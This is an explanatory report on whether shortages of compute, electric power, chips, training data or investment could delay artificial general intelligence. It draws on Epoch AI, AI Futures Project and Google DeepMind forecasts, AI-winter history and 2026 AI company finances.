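# Will money or software complexity slow the path to artificial general intelligence?

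## What AGI means and what AI progress is made from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Progress toward it depends on compute (the calculation used to train, test or run AI systems), the money to buy it, and software good enough to use it. People who study the subject disagree about whether any of these could run short. Some argue that no shortage of compute, money or programming skill will stop AGI, because all the inputs have grown fast for years and a shortfall in one leaves the others growing. Others argue that at least one shortage will delay AGI by decades, because chip factories, investors' budgets or human understanding of intelligence cannot keep up with what AGI requires. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "AGI" to mean different things.

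### Three working definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A footnote describes the standard differently, as top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panelists forecast the year in which most of them will agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

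Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, uses checklists of tests. Its easier question is now called "weakly general AI". In an older version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, one unified system had to pass a modest Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. The harder question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors on a prediction market, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio. According to a summary in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model car by robot, do well on a broad multiple-choice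 exam, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, criticized this list as both too hard and too easy. A system could do remote office work and still fail, because robotics lags behind other fields. It could also pass and be unable to do most remote jobs, because nothing on the list tests long projects or original scientific insight.

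The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replaces the single threshold with a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can do all of an AI company's programming. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company with this technology would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human at choosing experiments and learning from them, making human AI researchers obsolete. A "top-expert-dominating AI", which the group calls AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Group members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave median forecasts of mid-2028 and mid-2030, respectively, for the automated coder. In August 2026, the group clarified that its forecasts assume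 development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a lower bar, using "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

The date of AGI depends on which definition is used. Suppose a company builds an AI that outperforms the best experts at every cognitive task but costs 80 times as much to run as the people it could replace. It would already be AGI under the AI Futures Project's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would first require the running cost to fall sixteenfold, to five times the cost of human labor. That would take two years if costs fell fourfold a year, a rate that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative. Under the harder Metaculus list, the date would depend on when a robot can build the model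 car.

Real forecasts show the effect too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, compares two answers from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey is old for this field, so the 69-year gap matters more than the dates themselves. Wording alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays fixed. The review also notes that people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions, so definitions do not explain all of the disagreement.

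### Training, scaling laws and time horizons

Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the network some text, have it predict the next fragment, compare the prediction with the real one, and slightly adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

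Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks such as programming problems and reinforcing whatever led to success. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages have begun to use as much compute as text prediction, or more. Compute also matters after training, because a model that reasons at length before answering uses more of it and tends to do better.

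A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers train a range of smaller models, plot their errors, and extend the curve to larger ones. The curve is often close to a power law, in which each multiplication of compute by the same factor cuts the error by the same percentage. Take an invented example:

error = 2 × C^(−0.05)

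Here C is compute, as a multiple of some starting run. The error is 2.00 at C = 1, 1.78 at C = 10, 1.59 at C = 100, and 1.42 at C = 1,000. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%, so halving it to 1.00 requires roughly a million times the original compute. The gains are dependable, but each requires much more compute than the last, so the forecasts depend heavily on how fast compute grows.

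Actual scaling laws have predicted results well over limited ranges, though Genewein and colleagues cite cases where simple ones broke down. The inputs also have to grow in proportion. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, outperformed larger models trained on too little data for their size. The formula covers only a model's prediction error, so it doesn't show how much a drop from 1.59 to 1.42 would improve the model's work as an accountant.

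Time horizons are meant to measure something closer to work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A model with an 80% horizon of eight hours succeeds on 80% of tasks that would take an expert eight hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. METR, the research organization behind the best-known measurements, uses mostly software tasks, so a long horizon on those tasks may not carry over to law or management.

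Time horizons can also be used to grade AGI itself. *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "1-minute AGI" that beats humans at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage, a 1-hour version that can do most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a 1-day version that can develop apps and run scientific experiments. Using a horizon to predict when a milestone will arrive still takes a lot of judgment. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one. At the four-month doubling time he assumed, that change alone makes the milestone arrive about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project has since conceded that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

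### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues build up its growth rate from three factors:

- Hardware improves by about 1.5x a year, meaning that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as it did a year earlier. This trend is six decades old.
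- Spending on compute hardware has grown about 2.5x a year over the last decade. Together with better hardware this gives 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, close to the observed growth of about 4x a year in the compute behind the largest training runs.
- Algorithms improve by about 3x a year. One basis for this figure is the falling amount of compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

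The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10x a year. They consider this estimate cautious, with a wide margin of error in both directions. For example, some estimates put algorithmic progress as high as 6x a year, which would double the product.

If companies spent the same sum on chips every year instead of increasing it, the factor of 2.5 would become 1 and the product would fall to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. The table repeats this calculation for the other inputs and shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues think roughly that increase is possible by the end of the decade if no major obstacle appears.

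| What keeps growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25x | 2.9 |
| Hardware and algorithms (spending flat) | 4.5x | 4.6 |
| Spending and algorithms (hardware flat) | 7.5x | 3.4 |
| Hardware and spending (algorithms flat) | 3.75x | 5.2 |
| Hardware only | 1.5x | 17 |

Because the factors multiply, their contributions are most fairly compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms supply about 45% of the growth, spending 38% and hardware 17%. If spending stayed flat, this growth would slow by a little over a third. Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for running AI and find that, with no growth in investment, the compute cost of a fixed task would still fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

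This arithmetic wrongly treats the inputs as independent. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute, so a freeze in spending would probably lower the factor of 3 as well. The 4.5x is therefore better read as an upper estimate if budgets stay flat. Measuring how much compute an algorithm saves also requires deciding what counts as equal performance, and the answer varies with the test. The AI Futures Project raised this point in its August 2026 update and added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful.

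### Routes to AGI

How much a shortage hurts depends on how developers expect to reach AGI. The most direct route is to scale present methods with larger training runs, more data and more computation when answering, and this route depends most on money and chips. Genewein and colleagues write that there is fairly broad agreement that current methods alone are not enough for human-level AGI. They list several missing pieces, including the ability to keep learning after training ends, a much larger working memory, and sound decision-making in interactive settings. They expect large research communities to add some of these as extensions of existing systems. Kokotajlo is more skeptical of claimed limits, since deep learning has overcome one supposed barrier after another for ten years, but he too finds two of them plausible, namely continual learning and data efficiency (the ability to learn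 from few examples).

If extensions of current methods fail, researchers would need new learning methods, such as a different network architecture, a new way of adjusting parameters, or hardware that works more like neurons. Ideas would then be the scarce input. A new method might need far less compute than today's, or more, and nobody can predict from past trends when it will arrive.

Brain emulation would copy an existing intelligence instead of designing one. Scientists would scan a human brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, then run a simulation that reproduces their activity. This would require little theory of intelligence but a great deal of neuroscience, scanning technology and compute. In older forecasts, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used the brain only as a benchmark. They estimated how many operations per second it performs and predicted AGI for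 when computers would match it.

The remaining route is AI research automation, in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and engineers. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated coding first makes experiments faster to build. AI systems then improve at research taste, the skill of picking directions and interpreting results, until they no longer need human colleagues. Each gain speeds up the search for the next one, but the remaining ideas get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. If AI systems keep accelerating their own software progress on fixed hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In some runs of the model, the acceleration fizzles out and further progress has to wait for more chips. This route could make up for a shortage of human programmers, but it still needs compute for experiments.

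These routes can overlap. A company that scales up present methods may get from them the AI researcher that finds a new one.

### Three meanings of "slow"

An obstacle can stop progress, lower its growth rate, or delay a milestone. For every bottleneck they list, Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it would cause a plateau lasting years or only add friction. Progress would stop only if it met an obstacle that more compute and better algorithms could not overcome, such as a flaw in neural networks themselves. Lower growth is less serious, since effective compute that grows 4.5x a year instead of 11.25x is still growing very fast. A milestone can also be delayed without a lasting change in the growth rate, as when a two-year pause makes every later milestone arrive two years later.

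The more effective compute AGI needs, the longer a slowdown delays it. On the table's figures, flat spending postpones AGI by 1.7 years if it needs a thousand times today's effective compute, and by about three and a half years if it needs a million times. Flat spending alone would cause a 20-year delay only if AGI needed more than 30 factors of ten above today's effective compute. The delay is longer if algorithms stall while spending is flat, because hardware alone takes 17 years to deliver the first thousandfold increase.

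## Whether power, chips and data can keep up

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption (twofold) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold) grew at their peaks. In August 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined whether that pace could physically last until 2030. Its analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, covers electric power, chip production, training data and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays inside a computation. For each one, Epoch estimated how much would be available in 2030 and used that to calculate the largest training run it would allow. The analysis mostly left aside whether anyone would pay for such a run.

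OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train. If the largest training runs grow 4x a year from their 2024 size, they will reach about 2e29 FLOP in 2030. That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, and roughly the same jump as from GPT-2, which could produce only rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4.

### Electric power

To estimate the power such a run would need, Epoch started from a model whose developer had published the details. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws up to 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but its power demand would grow much less. Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that again,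 and a run three times as long would spread the work over more days:

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208

About 200 times 27 MW is a little under 6 gigawatts (GW), the figure Epoch uses. All US data centers together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024, and even an aluminum smelter rarely needs much more than 1 GW.

Epoch thought a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. A company could get more by spreading one training run over several sites. Epoch's central estimate had US data center capacity growing from 40 GW to 90 GW, of which ordinary internet and cloud services would take 60 GW. If the largest AI company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty in each step, Epoch's range was 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

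Building more power plants would raise the limit, and cost need not prevent it. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, and Epoch estimated that powering a cluster in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as its chips. Expanding the grid takes longer. A transmission line typically takes ten years, a new plant waits around five years for its connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Utilities also fight over who pays for the grid. When Amazon sought up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data center, two utilities tried to hold it to 300 MW, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. Epoch therefore assumed no growth in power supply beyond what utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

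### Chips and memory

An AI chip joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, combines the two in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory limited output more than the processors did. The 2 million H100s expected that year would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. But memory makers had sold nearly all their high-bandwidth output until 2026, and were expanding it largely by diverting capacity from ordinary computer memory, so AI companies compete for memory with buyers of phones and laptops.

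Epoch measured chip supply in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same total computing power. A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs almost 20 million. Assuming production grows between 30% and 100% a year, Epoch's median projection was that one company could use about 100 million for a single run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

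If TSMC gave all its advanced production to AI chips, and packaging and memory kept pace, the upper end would rise to 2e31 FLOP. Reaching that level would take new factories, complex equipment from many suppliers, and specially trained staff. Epoch judged power easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power plants and the United States has done it before, adding 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010.

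### Training data

Developers measure text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla results suggest about 20 tokens for each parameter. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of unique text, some 30 times the largest dataset known to have gone into a model by 2024. That much text suits a model with 25 trillion parameters:

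6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5e28 FLOP

Web text alone would therefore fall short of what a 2e29 FLOP training run needs. Epoch thought images and video could add about 400 trillion more tokens. Because model size should grow with the data, doubling the data quadruples the compute a developer can use well. Epoch's final range was 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, the widest of the four, because nobody knows how well images and video can replace text in teaching a model to reason.

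A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that the datasets used to train language models had been growing 2.7x a year. At that pace, developers could plausibly exhaust public human-written text before 2027. Epoch still expected compute to keep growing, mainly because developers had learned to make their own data.

This synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a model writes many solutions to a programming problem, a computer runs tests on each, and the developer trains the model on those that pass. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, a model can generate a lot of training data from a small set of human-written problems. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tens of millions of human tokens led to trillions of generated ones.

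Compute spent when a model is used can also become training data. Epoch's 2024 analysis cites a finding that letting a model reason step by step takes ten times as much compute per answer and improves the answer about as much as training with ten times as much compute would. A developer could have an existing model reason at length, then use the results to train a new model with ten times as much compute. Epoch estimated that generating the data would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. That increase would be modest if the method works, equal to half a year of growth at 4x a year. Epoch called the method very speculative and noted a risk of model collapse, in which models trained too heavily on machine-made text stagnate or get worse.

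In *Will scaling work*, an essay written partly as a debate between a believer and a skeptic, the skeptic claims that the scaling laws demand 100,000 times as much data as is available. He argues that better algorithms, images and repeated passes over the same text each give a one-time gain, while the demand for data keeps growing exponentially. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects far smaller shortfalls for the next few models, 4x for a 2028 model and 15x for a 2031 model. It expects a somewhat smaller step between those two models than between the 2026 and 2028 ones, so in its forecast data scarcity slows progress but does not stop it.

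The skeptic is right that one-off fixes cannot sustain exponential growth forever. Synthetic data is different in principle, because more compute produces more of it. But it is unclear how well it works outside subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. It may take years to learn whether a legal strategy or a management decision was good, and even then people may disagree. Language models can act as judges in such fields, but some of their mistakes will end up in the training data. If synthetic data fails there, AI could become superhuman at programming well before it meets a definition of AGI that covers every office job.

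### Latency

A training run processes its data in batches. Chips can work on all the examples in a batch at once, but each example must pass through the network's layers in order, forward and then backward, before the run can update the parameters and start the next batch. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size, adding examples to a batch barely improves the update. A bigger model has more layers and needs more data, so at some scale the run cannot finish in a reasonable time however many chips the developer buys.

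In one of Epoch's examples, communication between chips adds about 400 microseconds of latency per layer for each batch. With batches of 60 million tokens and a nine-month deadline, the largest possible training run is about 7e30 FLOP. Other assumptions give a range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, so latency should not limit training runs before 2030. Different wiring between chips, or larger groups of closely connected chips, would raise the limit.

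Spreading a training run over distant sites also adds less delay than one might expect. If an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber linked the major US data centers, each parameter update would require about 110 milliseconds of travel time, so a 300-day run would have time for roughly 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, that allows a run of around 6e31 FLOP. The cables' data capacity sets a tighter limit of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, but laying more fiber is cheap compared with buying the chips.

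### The combined estimate

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | What would raise the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 | New power plants, faster grid connections |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 | More packaging and memory production |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million | Synthetic data |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million | Better networks, larger batches |

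Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP were likely to be feasible by 2030, given all four constraints. It expected power to be the first limit and chip production the second. On this estimate, the historical growth in training compute could continue through the decade, though with little margin.

If power is at the low end of its range, the largest training run in 2030 would be 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of what the trend requires. That would still be 50 times the roughly 4e26 FLOP used to train Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. If training compute grew 4x a year, developers would reach that limit 2.8 years after Grok 3's release, around the end of 2027. Growth would then have to slow to the pace at which utilities add power and chips become more efficient.

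### How the forecast has held up

The Grok 3 figure of 4e26 FLOP comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would take a 500-fold increase. At 4x a year, that would take about 4.5 years, until around August 2029. If Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP, the remaining increase is 400-fold and would take 4.3 years, until late 2029. At 3x a year from Grok 3, the target would be reached in autumn 2030. The Grok models are a convenient baseline partly because so much about them is public, while many developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to estimate its size.

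*AI in 2030* projects a training run of about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, which is half the earlier figure, a small difference on this scale. The report also describes this run as using 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models, which would put those models at only 1e26 FLOP. The run would use 250 times as much compute as Grok 3.

Estimates of the power required have risen. The 2024 analysis assumed that training runs would become three times longer. Epoch has since found that developers have good reason to keep runs short, because a model that trains for too long may be out of date when it is finished. Without the longer runs, the same calculation gives about 17 GW instead of 6. Epoch's forecast with EPRI, based on growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year, is 4 to 16 GW for the largest run of 2030, and most of that range is above the earlier 6 GW. The range is the power developers would want if trends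 continued. Epoch did not model in detail whether utilities could supply it, and warns that the upper end may not be feasible.

Construction has moved quickly so far. According to EPRI, xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus, a Memphis data center with a peak demand of about 150 MW, while the GPT-4 cluster drew 22 MW. In September 2026, Epoch's list *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* showed Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW. A single site starting at that size would need to grow about 1.4x a year to reach 4 GW by the end of 2030, and about 2x a year to reach 16 GW. A 4 GW site looks well within reach. Reaching 16 GW would require a site that draws more power than any US power plant can produce, or a training run spread across several sites.

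Colossus also shows how a company can expand before the grid can supply enough power. The site drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand, and while doubling its size, xAI ran gas generators to cover the shortfall. On-site gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries, avoid years of waiting for a grid connection, but they can lead to disputes over permits and pollution.

The national outlook has improved as well. The 2024 analysis estimated that about 30 GW of US capacity would be available for AI in 2030, but the work with EPRI finds more than 50 GW plausible, up from 5 GW in 2025. Based on these figures, power shortages are more likely to delay particular sites or push them to other regions than to stop the growth of training compute before 2030.

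The world's stock of AI chips could also limit training runs. By Epoch's figures, training compute grows 4x to 5x a year, but the world's total AI computing power grows only about 2.3x. Training can outpace the total for now because a leading run uses just 2.5% of it while under way. If runs stay the same length and training compute grows 4x a year, that share grows 1.74x a year (4 ÷ 2.3) and reaches about 40% after five years. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch assumed that no single company would hold more than about 40% of the world's AI chips. From around 2030, the largest runs could therefore grow no faster than the total, unless they lasted longer or chip production sped up.

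*Slowdown After 2028* predicts an earlier slowdown, for financial reasons. It estimates that the largest training run in 2028 will use about 5e28 FLOP on a $140 billion system. If budgets then stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x. Two years at the slower rate would still bring the largest run to about 1e29 FLOP in 2030, which matches Epoch's later projection.

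### The brain as an existence proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people learn from far less data than AI systems do and that the human body runs on about 100 watts. They conclude that intelligence is possible with modest amounts of data and power, so a data shortage would slow developers only until they invent more efficient methods. They expect this to happen, given the field's talent, money and record of overcoming obstacles.

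The argument refutes one strong claim, that general intelligence by its nature requires gigawatts of power or a whole internet of text. It also shows how much room there is for improvement. A person who uses 100 watts for 20 years consumes about 17.5 megawatt-hours. A 6 GW run that lasted 216 days, three times as long as Llama's, would use about 31 million megawatt-hours, or nearly 2 million times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because evolution had shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before that person was born, and because a developer can copy a trained model repeatedly, which nobody can do with an educated adult.

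However, an existence proof doesn't show when something will be built. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. The brain may also owe its efficiency to things engineers cannot yet reproduce, such as dense three-dimensional wiring that would overheat in silicon. Yudkowsky and Soares support their optimism with an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That trend measures savings in compute, but it doesn't show that models need fewer examples, which is what a shortage of data would require. Even Kokotajlo considers data efficiency a plausible limit. If data did run short, AGI would depend on someone having a new idea, which can't be scheduled.

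### The physical limits of chips

Tim Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let large models run on little memory. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that human brains have reached a physical limit and that digital computers are close to a similar one. If human brains were any larger, he writes, a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy for both her own brain and her child's.

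His argument begins with how chips move data. A chip has to bring data together before it can calculate with it, and the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but help less with movement, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic units, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to keep them busy.

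Dettmers believes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory, circuits specialized for neural network arithmetic, and smaller number formats. These formats have shrunk from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and he argues from his own research that going below 4 bits would lose as much as it gained. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack might help until 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, close to the physical optimum.

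Each gain from scaling takes much more compute than the last, and for years cheaper chips offset much of the added cost. Once chips stop getting cheaper, developers have to pay all of it. Dettmers therefore expected scaling to last only one or two more years, ending by late 2027. His conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition, which includes physical work, so an AI system could do all of a lawyer's or programmer's work and still not count as AGI. He thinks robots will struggle because data from the physical world is expensive to collect.

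Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes a reply by Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for the company. Fu argues that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and systems answering users' requests often use less than 10%. He adds that current models were trained on older chips, so they don't yet show the effect of the newest clusters. Fu knows the waste at first hand because he works on making chips run more efficiently, but he also has a commercial interest in the subject because Together AI sells computing services.

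Fu's reply weakens the claim that progress must stop soon, but the gains from using chips better will also run out. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, which equals about 14 months of growth at 4x a year. Doubling it to 40% would equal six months of growth.

*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published before Dettmers's essay, gives more direct evidence against his view that chips have stopped improving. It reports that GPU performance per dollar has risen 1.3x a year on average. Nvidia's B100 came out a year and a half after the H100 and offered about 1.7 times its performance at a similar price. Epoch also cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50x improvement, which would take about 15 years at 1.3x a year. Dettmers could answer that some of the past gains came from the one-time features he lists, and Epoch's power forecast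 does include one of them, the doubling from 8-bit numbers. But *Slowdown After 2028* counts compute in a 16-bit format throughout and still finds performance per dollar improving 1.42x a year between recent generations of training systems, so smaller number formats cannot explain all of the improvement.

Even if Dettmers is right about chips, training compute can grow without better ones. Since 2018, most of the increase has come from using more chips at once, followed by longer training runs and then better hardware. But if chips never got cheaper, spending would have to grow 4x a year, instead of about 2.5x, for compute to keep growing 4x a year. After four years, a training budget would be 256 times its starting size, compared with 39 times on the present trend.

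## Whether the money will last

Even if chips keep improving at their usual rate, a training budget that follows the trend grows 39-fold in four years. AI funding has collapsed several times before, in periods called AI winters. It matters for forecasting whether those collapses caused research to stall or were a response to research that had already stopped producing results.

### The AI winters

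In the 1950s and early 1960s, US government agencies paid for research on translating Russian by computer. They then asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to review the results. In its 1966 report, ALPAC concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The agencies, which had spent around $20 million, soon ended most of this funding.

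Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to assess the field. He argued in 1973 that programs which solved toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew exponentially. A program with 10 options at each step must consider a million sequences for a six-step plan and a trillion for a twelve-step plan. The government then withdrew support for AI research at all but a few universities. AI researchers objected that Lighthill had misjudged their field, but they had no general solution to the problem he described.

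The third collapse also involved private money. During the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules written down after interviews with specialists. Some paid off, including one that saved Digital Equipment Corporation millions of dollars a year by configuring computer orders. But many were expensive to maintain, because every new product or exception required new rules, and they failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. The market for Lisp machines, the specialized computers that ran many of these programs, also collapsed in 1987, once ordinary workstations could do the same job for less. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI budget around the same time.

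In all three cases, the methods disappointed people before the funders left. The cuts did further damage because researchers with better ideas also lost funding. Neural network research had little money for long stretches, and nobody knows how much sooner it would have succeeded with more. Neural networks also needed faster computers, which kept improving through every AI winter because offices and households were buying them.

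AI has less of that protection now. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products in the third quarter of 2026, according to the German investor article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. If AI spending collapsed, chipmakers would lose much of the money that pays for better chips.

Some researchers have blamed slow progress toward AGI on a lack of money. Ben Goertzel, who heads the SingularityNET Foundation and helped popularize the term AGI, told Kathleen Walch of Forbes in 2020 that the main obstacles were too little funding and unsuitable computers, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* He thought that with reasonable funding, his own project was fairly likely to reach human-level AGI in five to seven years, or between 2025 and 2027.

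Goertzel believed that Google and Microsoft had plenty of money for AI but were wasting it on "intellectual dead ends", because he expected deep neural networks to reach their limits soon. That prediction now looks wrong. His own design never received comparable sums, so nobody can say what it would have achieved with them. In another interview, titled *Ben Goertzel*, he said that most past AGI projects had failed for conceptual reasons and not for lack of hardware or funding. That explanation fits the history of the AI winters better.

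### How the money circulates

A cloud company such as Amazon or Google builds data centers, paying with profits from its older businesses and increasingly with debt. An AI developer rents them with investors' money, trains a model and sells access to it. When revenue rises, investors put in more money, the developer signs a bigger contract for compute, and the cloud company plans its next data centers around that contract. Each cycle costs more than the last, so revenue has to keep growing.

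Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks capital expenditure, the money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their own guidance for the full year adds up to $720 billion to $740 billion:

| Company | Planned capital expenditure in 2026 |
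|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Microsoft lowered its spending figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, not because demand weakened. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

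OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest independent AI developers. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish them in a prospectus. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* summarizes those results.

OpenAI is private, and most of its figures come from unnamed people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on one for its revenue figure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats an operating loss figure that The Information got from an unnamed source. The run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, comes from a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

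| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (unnamed source) | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) | $0.57 billion |
| Run rate | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) | About $68 billion (third-quarter revenue times four) |
| Funds held at the end of September | More than $130 billion | $132 billion |
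| Spending commitments, nearly all for compute | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | $895.4 billion by 2045 |

The run rates are only roughly comparable, because the two companies have counted revenue differently. OpenAI's run rate had also stopped growing. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on the record that it was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The unnamed sources put it at about the same level two months later, which was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The sources blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

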